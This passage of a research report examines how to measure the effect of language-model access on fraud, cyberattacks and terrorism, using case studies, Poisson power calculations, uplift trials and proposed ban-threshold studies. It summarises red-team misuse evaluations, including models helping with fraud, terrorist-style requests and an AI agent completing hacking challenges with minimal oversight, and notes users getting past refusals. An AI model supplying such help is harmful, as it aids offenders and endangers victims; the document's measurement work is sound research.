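A 2017 leak of hacking tools shows when an irreversible release leaves clear evidence. That April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread to hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries. Many of those computers did not have the fix installed. In June, EternalBlue was also used by NotPetya, a destructive program that caused billions of dollars in damage.

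Investigators could link both attacks to the leak because the malware contained the leaked method. Language models rarely leave such a trace, since code from a model can look like code from a person. The leak also gave attackers a finished tool that few others had, so its effect appeared within weeks. An open-weight model gives attackers general help that they may already get elsewhere, and a gradual increase in ordinary crime is much harder to detect than a worldwide outbreak.

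Even the leak's marginal contribution is uncertain. Without it, the attackers might have worked out the flaw from Microsoft's fix, or spread their malware more slowly by other means. American and British officials attributed WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russia, and states have more resources to develop alternatives than ordinary criminals do.

### Staged releases as planned experiments

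Staged and delayed releases in 2026 let researchers plan the comparison in advance. If a company gives a new model to some customers or countries before others, those still waiting can serve as the less exposed group. Researchers could publish their outcome measure and method beforehand, which would keep them from choosing a starting date after seeing the crime figures.

A company that releases a model to its most trusted customers first will find little misuse among them, whatever the model can do. If it holds the model back until its safeguards improve, researchers can observe the effect of the safer version but not of the one that caused concern. Choosing customers from a waiting list by lottery would avoid the first problem. The company could then compare how many accounts it later bans for fraud among customers who were chosen and those who weren't, though a ban doesn't show that anyone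 lost money.

Victims' reports would be a better outcome, but they rarely identify the offender's account. Randomizing the release by language could avoid this problem for some products. Suppose a company has a new voice feature ready in 20 languages and releases it in ten of them, chosen at random, three months before the rest. Banks and police could count telephone scams by language, wherever the caller was. Randomization would make parallel trends much more plausible, although with only 20 languages the two groups could still differ by chance. The company would also have to block the feature in the other ten languages, and rivals would have to avoid launching their own during those three months.

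Changes in usage limits can also serve as natural experiments. In the first attempt to use them this way, Wu looked at releases of new trading programs around six announcements about AI usage limits and access in 2026 and found no sign of a burst afterwards. But releases were so sporadic that a few busy traders dominated the counts, and only a handful of days, all around one announcement, had enough normal days for comparison. If researchers had known the schedule of changes in advance, they could have chosen a more common outcome and asked the company to keep other changes away from those dates.

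## Weapons attempts and other events too rare for trend analysis

A study of fraud can draw on hundreds of thousands of reports a year, but a country may have only two or three known attempts to build or use a particular kind of weapon. Counts this small vary widely by chance, so a before-and-after comparison or a difference-in-differences study would need decades of data to find even a large effect of model access.

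### How much a small count varies

If events happen independently at an average rate of λ (lambda) a year, the number in any one year follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k events) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

If weapons attempts average two a year, about one year in seven will have four or more by chance. If the average then doubles to four, about a quarter of years will still have two or fewer. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its average, so typical chance variation is 71% of the average when the average is two, but 0.1% when it is a million.

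Suppose an analyst compares equal periods before and after a model's release. The following approximation gives the length of each period needed for an 80% chance of detecting a change from a events a year to b, at the usual 5% significance level:

years on each side = 3.92 / (√b − √a)²

Detecting a doubling from two attempts a year to four would take about 11 years of data before language models became available and 11 years after. An exact test for small counts would need somewhat more.

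| Events a year before the release | Years to detect a doubling | A 50% rise | A 10% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 (biological attacks worldwide) | 35 | 118 | about 2,500 |
| 2 (invented) | 11 | 39 | about 820 |
| 45 (terrorist attacks in the EU in 2025) | 0.5 | 1.7 | 37 |

Even these figures are optimistic. Eleven years after ChatGPT's release is late 2033, and by then the models and much else will have changed. Attacks also cluster, because one attacker inspires another or a group runs a campaign. If clustering makes the variance of the count twice its average, the required period doubles. Adding a comparison country doesn't help much. It reduced the noise in the fraud example because the two countries' counts rose and fell together, but the chance variation in two small counts is mostly independent, so subtracting one from the other adds noise.

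Years without events are also hard to interpret. If events happen at an average rate of λ a year, the probability of none in n years is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. So n years without an event are compatible with a rate of up to about 3/n a year. Suppose a certain kind of attack used to happen once in 20 years, and none has happened in the four years since ChatGPT's release. The rate could still have risen to 0.75 a year, 15 times the old one.

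### Base rates and what they leave out

The Global Terrorism Database, an academic catalogue of attacks drawn from news reports, lists more than 88,000 bombings since 1970 but only 33 attacks with biological agents from 1970 to 2019. Chemical attacks are more common than biological ones but far rarer than bombings. The 33 biological attacks killed nine people and injured 806. A single case in 1984, when members of a religious group in Oregon contaminated restaurant food, accounted for 751 of the injuries (93%), so a trend in injuries would be even less stable than a trend in attacks.

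Bombings are frequent enough for trend analysis worldwide, but most happen in wars and insurgencies. In the European Union, Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* counts 45 terrorist attacks of all kinds in 2025. ASIS International, a security professionals' association, puts the 2024 total at 58. If the underlying rate had not changed, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. Terrorism arrests rose from 449 to 486 over the same period, which is also within the range of chance.

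These totals include attacks that failed or that police prevented, 24 of the 58 in 2024. If police start to intervene earlier, a plot that would have been recorded as a foiled attack may appear only as an arrest for possessing illegal material. Governments also have reasons to keep some foiled plots secret, particularly if they involve chemical or biological weapons, and an attempt that fails at home may leave no evidence. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), from a research institute on extremism, relies partly on open-source reporting, which can't cover plots that officials have not disclosed.

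The counts also depend on definitions. Europol notes that the EU has no common legal definition of violent extremism. Italy reported 11 of the EU's 12 left-wing and anarchist attacks in 2025, which could mean that most of these attacks happened there or that other countries classify similar acts differently. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and found that the boundaries between ideologies are blurring. Officials then have to decide whether an attacker with mixed grievances was a terrorist. If there are only two events a year, classifying two cases differently can double the count or reduce it to zero.

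### Tracing individual attacks

Researchers can instead examine attacks one at a time. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), from the counter-terrorism think tank ICCT, reports at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. That is about six a year, compared with 45 attacks in the EU alone in 2025. The two counts use different definitions, so their ratio isn't the share of plots that involved AI, but AI seems to feature in a minority of known plots. The true number of plots involving AI is probably higher, because investigators have to find an attacker's chatbot conversations and make them public before the AI use is known.

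More cases of attackers using AI would not necessarily mean more harm. Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, describe a rapid increase, but some increase would occur even if models were useless to attackers, because more attackers will have used chatbots as these become ordinary tools, just as more attackers now use online maps.

Process tracing, a method from political science, reconstructs the steps that led to an outcome and tests competing explanations against the evidence for each step. To assess the role of model access, the analyst asks which step would have failed without the model, and whether the attacker already had the information the model provided or could easily have found it elsewhere.

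On 1 January 2025, a US Army special forces soldier shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the vehicle exploded. Police said he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. The local sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called this use of AI a "game changer" (CBS News, *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*) and said it was the first case he knew of on American soil in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a particular device (MPR News, 2025). OpenAI said ChatGPT had provided information "already publicly available on the internet" and warnings against harmful or illegal activity (Scripps News).

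The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that the soldier consulted ChatGPT on 27 December, the day before he rented the vehicle. The answers therefore came early enough to affect the attack, but the timing doesn't show that he needed them. He had military training, and McMahill's remarks about how new the case was don't address what the soldier could have done with a search engine. Fortune (2025) reported that the explosion caused minor injuries to seven people and almost no damage to the hotel. Even if the attack had depended entirely on ChatGPT, the model's contribution to physical harm to bystanders and property would have been small.

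In Palm Springs, California, the evidence points more strongly to help from another person. A man bombed a fertility clinic there on 17 May 2025, killing himself and injuring others. The US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* (2025) reports that, according to records from an AI chat application, the bomber researched explosives in January. Three days later, a second man came to stay with him for two weeks. Prosecutors accused the visitor of sending him large quantities of explosive materials and said the two had spent time "running experiments" in a garage. According to the Kyabram Free Press, the visitor had been stockpiling for years.

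If the allegations are true, the attack would probably have failed, or at least been harder to carry out, without the visitor's supplies. The visitor might also have been able to explain whatever the chatbot explained, and the bomber had almost four more months to look for information elsewhere. The visitor died in custody, KIRO 7 reported, so this account will not be tested at trial.

The group accused of a car bombing near Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025, which killed 11 people, had sources besides ChatGPT. The Pioneer's *NIA chargesheets 10 in Red Fort car bomb blast case* (2026) cites media reports that one of the accused had used ChatGPT and YouTube to research weapons, including a type that the bomber didn't use at the Red Fort. *Red Fort blast accused’s device held jihadist texts, alleges NIA* (Kumar, 2026) reports that investigators say they also recovered instructional manuals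 on explosives. Having manuals would make it less likely that the group needed a chatbot, although a chatbot can answer questions from readers who can't follow a manual. An investigator would need to know whether the conversations solved a problem that the group was stuck on.

Public descriptions of attacks involving AI often don't address whether the attackers could have found the same information without it. For example, OECD's incident database entry *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026) calls AI's role in such attacks "pivotal" because it provided information that facilitated the harm. The entry, part of which is AI-generated, doesn't address whether that information was available elsewhere.

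Some attacks need no technical help. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, includes a 2025 school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, among the cases it uses to ask whether chatbots can shape a person's grievances and intentions. To trace that kind of influence, an analyst would need evidence of what the attacker wanted before the conversations began. A list of the steps in preparing the attack would not include that evidence, but diaries or friends might provide it.

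Process tracing can support a conclusion about one attack, but estimating a total requires data on many attacks. Suppose analysts traced eleven plots and found that one would have failed without a model. The estimated share of plots that depended on a model would be 9%, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 41%. Both figures assume that the eleven are a random sample of plots involving AI, but they are the ones that police discovered and discussed in public.

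### The probability of causation

Courts face a similar problem when someone with cancer sues over exposure to a chemical. Nobody can tell from the tumour what caused it, so experts sometimes use the risk ratio for a group of exposed people to calculate a probability for one of them:

probability of causation = 1 − 1/RR

Suppose people who use a model commit 150 attacks, and the same people would have committed 100 without it. The risk ratio (RR) is 1.5. The model accounts for 50 of the 150 attacks, so the probability that it caused any given one is one third. This probability is the attributable fraction among exposed people, applied to a single attack. It exceeds one half only when RR is greater than 2.

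The formula, like the attributable fraction, requires a risk ratio adjusted for confounders, and it also requires the individual to be typical of the group. An average ratio of 1.5 might combine trained soldiers, for whom the model makes no difference, with novices, for whom it triples the risk. The probability of causation would then be zero for a soldier and two thirds for a novice.

The formula also assumes that access never prevents an attack, but bad advice can prevent one. The Decoder describes how a faction of the Nigerian insurgency Boko Haram used AI to imitate motorcycle jumps from a film, so that its fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. If model access in the invented example prevented 20 of the original 100 attacks and caused 70 new ones, the total would still be 150 and the risk ratio 1.5, but the model would have caused 70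 of the 150 attacks, or 47%. The formula's result of one third is therefore only a lower limit if access can prevent attacks.

Timing is another problem. In tests of four chatbots, the US Congress's audit agency GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that they assembled existing information in hours rather than weeks or months. A model might therefore bring forward an attack that would have happened later in the same year. A risk ratio for the whole year would not count that attack as additional, although police would have less time to prevent it.

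The formula for the probability of causation takes a risk ratio as an input and applies it to a single case, but researchers have no reliable risk ratio for weapons attacks.

### Case-control comparisons

Epidemiologists often study rare diseases with case-control studies, which start with patients and compare how common an exposure was among them and among similar people without the disease. For weapons attempts, the cases could be extremists who attempted an attack, and the controls could be extremists with similar views and backgrounds who did not.

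Suppose 6 of 12 attackers had used a model for planning or research, compared with 8 of 24 controls. The odds of use are 6/6 among attackers and 8/16 among controls, so the odds ratio is 2, which for rare events is close to the risk ratio. The 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 8.2, which includes both a halving of the risk and an eightfold increase. Because there are only 12 attackers, even thousands of controls with the same rate of use would narrow the interval only to about 0.6 to 6.2.

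Measuring model use could be a worse problem than the sample size. After an attack, police search the attacker's phone and computer and may obtain chat logs from the provider. Nobody searches a control's devices as thoroughly. If 16 of the 24 controls had used a model and the researchers found only half of them, the true odds ratio would be 0.5 instead of the estimated 2. Interviews don't solve this, because extremists may be reluctant to admit what they asked.

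An analyst could also compare how often plots with and without model use ended in an attack, but this comparison can be biased because using a model can affect whether police discover a plot. If a provider reports a suspicious conversation and police make an arrest, the plot enters the record as a foiled plot that involved a model, whereas a plotter who consulted nobody and gave up never enters the record. Model users could then appear to succeed less often even if the models had helped them.

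### Counting commoner events instead

Arrests, purchases of restricted materials and reports of people at risk of radicalisation are much more frequent than attacks. Under the formula for Poisson counts, detecting a 10% rise from a base of 486 arrests a year takes about 3.4 years of data on each side of the comparison, compared with 37 years for the EU's 45 attacks. Precursor events can also reveal a change before anyone is hurt.

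It is difficult to infer the number of attacks from the number of precursor events. The number of attacks is the number of precursor events multiplied by the share that lead to one, plus any attacks with no recorded precursor. If chatbots double the number of people who research weapons out of curiosity, but few of the newcomers intend any harm, the precursor count will rise much more than the number of attacks. The opposite error, in which the precursor count falls while the threat grows, is more dangerous. It could happen if plotters who once had to ask strangers on a forum for advice, and risked meeting an informant, now ask a downloaded model in private.

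The definitions used in precursor records also change. In 2024, officials in England and Wales added categories such as a fascination with extreme violence or mass-casualty attacks to their system of referrals for suspected radicalisation, according to START InSight, a research group. Only a limited number of referrals go on to further stages. A rise in the total after 2024 could come from the new categories, worried teachers or chatbots, and researchers couldn't tell which from the total alone.

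Tests of models provide less direct evidence about attacks. DW reports that Tech Against Terrorism, an online monitoring organisation, sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist uses and judged 32% of the responses usable. Such a test can be repeated on each new model, but it measures what models provide, not how many people ask for it or act on it.

A more promising approach would be to study groups that attack often. Boko Haram is fighting an insurgency, so its attacks may be numerous enough to compare over time or between factions. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) draws on interviews conducted in 2025 and 2026 with former members, who said the group had begun using AI years earlier. If interviews could establish when each faction began using AI, researchers could compare its attacks before and after that point with those of factions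 that started later. Military offensives and shifts in territory would be serious confounders, and the result might not apply to a lone attacker in Europe.

### When the prior does most of the work

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the rate of attacks before seeing the new data, and then updates it. For Poisson counts, a common prior has an average of c/d, where d can be read as the number of years of data that the analyst's initial opinion is worth. The updated average is

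(c + number of attacks) / (d + number of years)

Suppose a sceptic and a worried analyst both estimate the rate of mass-casualty attacks carried out with a language model's help. Both start with c = 1, but the sceptic starts with d = 50 and the worried analyst with d = 2.

| | Prior estimate, attacks a year | After four years with none | After four years with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.02 | 0.019 | 0.037 |
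| Worried analyst | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

After four years without an attack, their estimates differ by a factor of nine. It would take 46 such years to bring them within a factor of two. Most of the difference comes from the priors, so a report that gave only one estimate would hide how much it depends on the choice of prior.

The method is still useful because analysts have to state their priors, which others can then challenge. Historical base rates can inform a prior for H(0), the harm without models, and laboratory uplift trials can inform one for how much models help. But the same four years of data can't show that either prior was right.

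### Whether an absence of attacks is reassuring

The known cases described here involve conventional weapons, and there are good reasons to think this is not just chance. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that guns and bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. It argues that attackers prefer methods they know will work, because a failed innovation wastes time and money and embarrasses the group. START InSight (2026) found that 92% of the incidents it recorded in Europe in 2025 were individual and often improvised attacks, which usually need little expertise. GNET describes extremists' adoption of generative AI as slow and piecemeal, with limited impact. Lecerf and colleagues found that European governments' assessments of the threat were broadly stable.

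An absence of attacks can also rule out the most alarming predictions. If models had led to an average of two mass-casualty attacks a year, the chance of seeing none in four years would be about 1 in 3,000. Secrecy is a weaker objection here because a government can hide a foiled plot much more easily than hundreds of deaths.

The same record is much less informative about smaller or more recent increases. The four years of data cover both the models of 2022 and the much stronger ones of 2026, so only the most recent data bear directly on current models. Broekaert and Clarke, who are sceptical of alarming accounts of terrorists' use of AI, cite a theory by the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin that violent extremists adopt technologies that are cheap, simple and easy to obtain, and chatbots fit that description. According to The Decoder, some former Boko Haram members told Juelich that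 the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, although its use of AI remained conventional.

A low rate of attacks also does not mean that the expected harm is low. If model access added a 1% chance each year of an attack that killed 100,000 people, it would add an average of 1,000 deaths a year, yet there would be about a 90% chance of no such attack in a given decade. Four years without a large attack are therefore good evidence that such attacks are not frequent, but almost no evidence about whether model access adds a 1% annual risk of one.

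## Combining uplift trials, provider logs and crime records

No single source measures the effect of model access on crime, but researchers can split the harm into factors and look for evidence about each. For one type of crime in one year,

expected harm = attempts × success rate × loss per success

If access multiplies attempts by 1.2, the success rate by 1.1 and the loss by 1.05, it multiplies expected harm by about 1.39. An analyst who measured only the success rate would report a 10% increase and miss most of the effect.

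| Factor | Evidence that can inform it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Email filters, providers' logs, interviews with offenders | Offenders who use open-weight models or escape detection |
| Success rate | Uplift trials for skill, bank and network records for outcomes | Trials seldom include defenders who respond |
| Loss per success | Complaints, bank records, victim surveys | Victims who never notice or never report |

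An uplift trial can measure how much a model improves someone's skill, but not how many people would attempt a crime, because the researchers recruit the participants and set the task. Measuring how many people attempt crimes, and how banks and network defenders respond, requires observational data.

Multiplying averages can also mislead. Suppose experienced offenders make 1,000 attempts a year without models and 10% succeed. With models, 12% of their attempts succeed, and newcomers make another 2,000 attempts, of which 2% succeed. Successes rise from 100 to 160, but the overall success rate falls from 10% to 5.3%. It is better to estimate the factors separately for each skill level, because the overall rate alone could suggest that models made offenders less effective.

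### Trials in hacking and biology

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a randomised trial of whether AI helps people hack. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, report that 157 people attempted three simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use leading models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without a model. On the easiest one, access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants.

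Most of the estimated effects were not statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that access made no difference. Suppose 48% of 40 novices with a model completed the attack, compared with 30% of 40 novices without one. The 95% interval for the 18-point difference would run from about −3 to 39 points.

Novices benefited most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that a model gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue. This could affect the number of attempts as well as the success rate, because people who would have given up at the start might carry on. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with a model and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but neither result was statistically significant. Also, if a model helps weaker participants to finish, the finishers with a model are no longer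 similar to those without one, even though the original groups were.

These results went out of date quickly. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models carry out tasks on a computer, using models available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with minimal human oversight. Participants in the original trial had almost never completed the harder attacks in up to eight hours. The retest had no human participants or control group, but estimates of late-2026 success rates based on the 2025 trial would probably be far too low. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 practitioners about problems with such trials. The solutions they document include standard task libraries,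 which would make it easier to repeat a trial as models change.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of hands-on laboratory work that has both peaceful and dangerous uses. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction.

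Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62). The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. Models may therefore have helped people progress, though not enough for many to finish in the time available.

Bad advice may explain part of the result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) re-examined one task using participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. The original analysis implied that 56 people with models had made the right choices before starting the practical work, and 12 of them succeeded (21%). The notebooks showed that only 29 had chosen an approach that could work, so the success rate of the practical work could be as high as 41%. Those 29 may have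 been more capable than the others, in which case better advice would help the others less than this rate suggests. But 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, so a new trial could find a larger effect.

Results from tests on a computer are very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 10 novices from outside science and engineering and 47 with a technical background. Participants with model access were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Correct answers don't require practical skill, so 4.16 is not a valid multiplier for success in a laboratory.

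Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, compared written plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Specialists scored the plans without knowing who had used a model, and the study confirmed a material improvement only in the radiological domain. The study also tested whether a model improves an existing plan, but no group revised its plans without one. Participants worked without a model on the first day and revised their plans with one on the second, so any improvement from a second day of work would count as an effect of the model.

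### The UK evaluation of help with fraud

For fraud, the AI Security Institute tested models without human users. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models for help with romance scams, impersonating a chief executive and identity theft. Each test used 12 fixed requests covering the stages of the crime. The study included 20,088 evaluations. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 6 on how ready the material was to use and, separately, on how much it improved on web search.

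Models refused or gave only generic information in 88.5% of answers, which scored 1 or 2 for readiness. Only 5.6% of answers scored 4 or more for readiness, but the share was 22.5% for two open-weight models without safeguards. When answers were compared with web search, 67.5% scored 1 or 2. Mai and colleagues conclude that information from current models provides relatively little uplift unless users make extensive efforts to get around safeguards.

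A low percentage of useful answers is less reassuring if an offender can keep asking. If each of the 12 answers in a conversation independently had a 5.6% chance of being ready to use, about half of all conversations would contain at least one such answer. The answers are probably not independent, so the true share is likely lower, but it could still be well above 5.6%.

According to the paper, the comparison with web search also relied on experts' judgements of what a search would find, and nobody carried out the searches. This is less direct than the summary on the institute's website suggests, where Mai and colleagues describe measuring help "relative to a standard web search baseline". A trial with real searches could have given a larger or smaller difference.

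The evaluation also misses help that requires no criminal knowledge. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes scam networks the company banned, which mostly used ChatGPT for relatively simple tasks such as translation. Translation can increase the number of attempted scams even if the model provides no information about how to commit fraud.

### Why volunteers may not predict offenders

A trial estimates the effect of access on its participants, who may differ from offenders in skill. If both groups' skills are known, researchers can reweight the results. On RAND's easiest attack, the effect was 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants. The average effect would be 11.5 points if offenders were half novices and half technical, and 6.3 if 90% were technical. Researchers would still have to study offenders to learn the actual mix, and reweighting doesn't correct for unmeasured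 differences, such as determination.

Volunteers may also have fewer alternatives than offenders. Hong and colleagues blocked messaging services and did not let participants post questions on forums, which kept other people's help from affecting the comparison. A real offender can ask an accomplice, pay a specialist or use ready-made tools, as beginners on the cybercrime forums do. A model adds less for that offender than for someone working alone with a search engine.

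Other differences could make a trial's estimate too low. Half of the participants with AI in RAND's trial had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. An offender with a suitable open-weight model might not meet any refusals. Offenders can also spend months on a single target, while trials have a time limit. But real targets may respond. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders because the existing challenges use passive systems.

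According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of Hong and colleagues' trial found a fivefold uplift. They therefore don't expect harm to rise in proportion to success in a trial. These forecasts are judgements rather than measurements, but they allow for the fact that most people who could do harm don't try.

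### From plausible misuse to observed use

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) proposes assessing misuse in three stages. The first is plausibility, or whether a model can be used for a particular crime at all, which specialists test by trying to make it help. The second is performance, or how well, reliably and cheaply it helps compared with other tools, and uplift trials belong to this stage. The third is observed use, which researchers study through providers' monitoring, investigations and incident databases.

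At the third stage, Goldstein and Sastry ask who uses the model, for what and how often. The answers can change what the earlier stages test. For example, specialists might test whether a model can help terrorists develop a weapon, then discover that terrorists use it to arrange travel and communications. A trial of scientific skill would not have measured that help.

A model can pass all three tests and still add no harm if the scammers who use it would have earned as much with their old templates. Observed use also has a selection problem. Goldstein and Sastry warn that undetected cases may differ from detected ones, and that collecting more public cases can make the bias worse. For example, if a provider is better at spotting clumsy fraudsters than skilled ones, its detected cases will overrepresent the clumsy ones.

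### Following one number through a risk model

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) try to use such evidence to estimate the annual damage from nine types of cyberattack. They multiply the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success.

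One factor, for example, is the probability that an attack succeeds. Suppose incident data and case studies suggest that 4% of attacks succeed without AI. Experts look at a model's score on a standard hacking test and estimate the probability for attackers who use a model that good. They might choose 6%, with a plausible range from 4% to 10%. The researchers fit a probability distribution to that range and do the same for the other factors. A computer then repeatedly draws one value from each distribution and multiplies the values, which gives a distribution of annual damage.

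If 100 criminal groups each make five attempts a year and each success causes $2 million in damage, a 4% success rate means 20 successes and $40 million in damage. A 6% rate means 30 successes and $60 million in damage, so the marginal contribution is $20 million. Success rates from 4% to 10% correspond to marginal contributions from zero to $60 million, before allowing for uncertainty about anything else.

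Multiplying the four factors increases the uncertainty. If each could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about four. If all the errors go the same way, it could be wrong by a factor of 16.

In Murray and colleagues' study, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the nine attack types. Their estimates varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for the probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1. Those three are also the quantities that uplift trials can't measure. To cover more attack types, the researchers had language models stand in for experts, and a human specialist checked for implausible answers. The results indicated that the AI of the time increased risk for seven of the nine attack types, though Murray and colleagues advise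 against using the exact numbers for decisions.

Sometimes the starting number is hypothetical. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* examines what would happen if AI gave a quarter of moderately skilled attackers the ability to make the rare tools behind self-spreading attacks like WannaCry. Under this assumption, cybersecurity experts and forecasters roughly tripled their median probability of an attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026. Their median estimate of total annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. These figures are useful for deciding what to test, but they don't include the probability that the assumption is true.

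Researchers could check such a model against crime records, if the records are complete enough. Suppose the model in the first example predicts 20 successful attacks without AI and 30 with it, and the records contain 12. If between 40% and 60% of attacks are reported, the true number is between 20 and 30, so the records are consistent with both predictions. If the records contained 40 attacks, the true number would be at least 67, and both predictions would be much too low.

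Checking each factor separately is more informative than checking only the total. For example, 1,000 attempts with a 3% success rate produce the same 30 successes as 500 attempts with a 6% rate. Email filters could count attempts, and victims' reports could be used to count successes. But even a perfect match would confirm only the prediction for the world with models, H(1). The estimate for the world without them, H(0), would still depend on the experts' baseline.

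### When defenders have models too

Risk models that cover only attackers can get the sign of the net effect wrong. OpenAI has evidence that people use ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, which it estimates is up to three times as often as others use it for scams.

Suppose there would be 1,000 frauds a year without language models. Offenders' access to models raises attempts by 20% and the success rate by 10%, while access for banks and potential victims prevents 30% of the frauds that would otherwise succeed.

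| Who has a model (invented figures) | Frauds |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,000 |
| Offenders only | 1,320 |
| Banks and potential victims only | 700 |
| Everyone | 924 |

General access reduces fraud by 76 cases in this example, although offenders' access adds 224. If banks and victims prevented only 20% of frauds, general access would instead add 56 cases. The break-even prevention rate is about 24%.

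We can't tell which case is closer to reality from OpenAI's ratio of three scam checks to each use for a scam. A scammer can use one conversation to write a message for thousands of people, while someone who checks a suspicious text usually protects only one person, who might have ignored it anyway. At that ratio, the checks offset the scams only if each check prevents, on average, at least a third as much harm as each use for a scam adds. The true ratio may be lower, because OpenAI can count only the scams it recognises. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in a favourable comparison.

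### A proposal for linking bans to crimes

Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database of correlations between AI misuse and malicious cyber activity. Comparing accounts on either side of a ban threshold could show what offenders would have done without a model, which correlations would not. The following design is a proposal, and no provider appears to have published such a study.

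Suppose a provider's software gives each account a fraud score from 0 to 100, and the provider bans accounts that score 80 or more. An account at 80 should be much like one at 79, except that its owner loses access. Econometricians call this a regression discontinuity design, and the estimate is

effect of a ban = later crime rate just above the threshold − later crime rate just below it

Risk also rises gradually with the score, so an analyst would fit separate lines below and above 80 and measure the gap between them at that point. The provider would ban the same accounts as usual, so the study would not require leaving known fraudsters active.

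To measure later crime, researchers could look for details that appear in both a user's conversations and victims' complaints, such as telephone numbers, web addresses and payment accounts. The provider and the police would convert these details into codes using a shared secret key. Without the key, someone could work out the telephone numbers behind the codes, because there are few enough possible numbers to encode them all and compare the results. An independent body would match the codes and release only totals for each range of scores, withholding very small totals.

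Suppose 2,000 accounts fall just below the threshold and 2,000 just above it, and complaints in the following year match 8% and 6% of them, respectively. If we ignore the gradual rise, the ban reduced the rate by 2 points (95% interval 0.4 to 3.6). If half of the banned users moved to another model and the other half stopped using models, the effect of losing all models was about 4 points per user.

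In practice, most crimes would leave no detail to match. If only a tenth of the cases could be linked, the rates would be 0.8% and 0.6%, and the study would need more than 20,000 accounts in each group for the same chance of detecting the difference. A large provider might have that many suspicious accounts, but several providers may have to pool their data.

The comparison fails if offenders can keep their scores just below the threshold. An unusually large number of accounts at 78 and 79 would suggest this. It also fails if a ban changes what police know. If the provider reports banned users to investigators, police will discover more of their crimes, and the ban will seem less effective than it was. The outcome should therefore come from complaints that victims made without prompting from the provider or the police. If human reviewers sometimes overrule the software, researchers should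 compare accounts by their original scores and adjust for how many were actually banned.

Even a well-run study would measure only the harm a provider can prevent by banning accounts near the threshold. It would not cover the most dangerous accounts, which score far above the threshold, or the least suspicious, which score far below. It would also leave out fraud by people whom a model had taught to commit it before the ban, and the effect of models on defenders.

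Researchers should register the analysis in advance, as Hong and colleagues did for their trial. The plan would fix the threshold, the range of scores, the types of crime, the follow-up period and how to treat people who open new accounts. Without one, an analyst could try 20 combinations and report the most striking result. If bans had no effect and the 20 tests were independent, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one was statistically significant at the 5% level. The provider should also agree to publication before anyone matches the data.

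### Who holds the data and what they might leave out

| Holder | Relevant data | Reason to share | Reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
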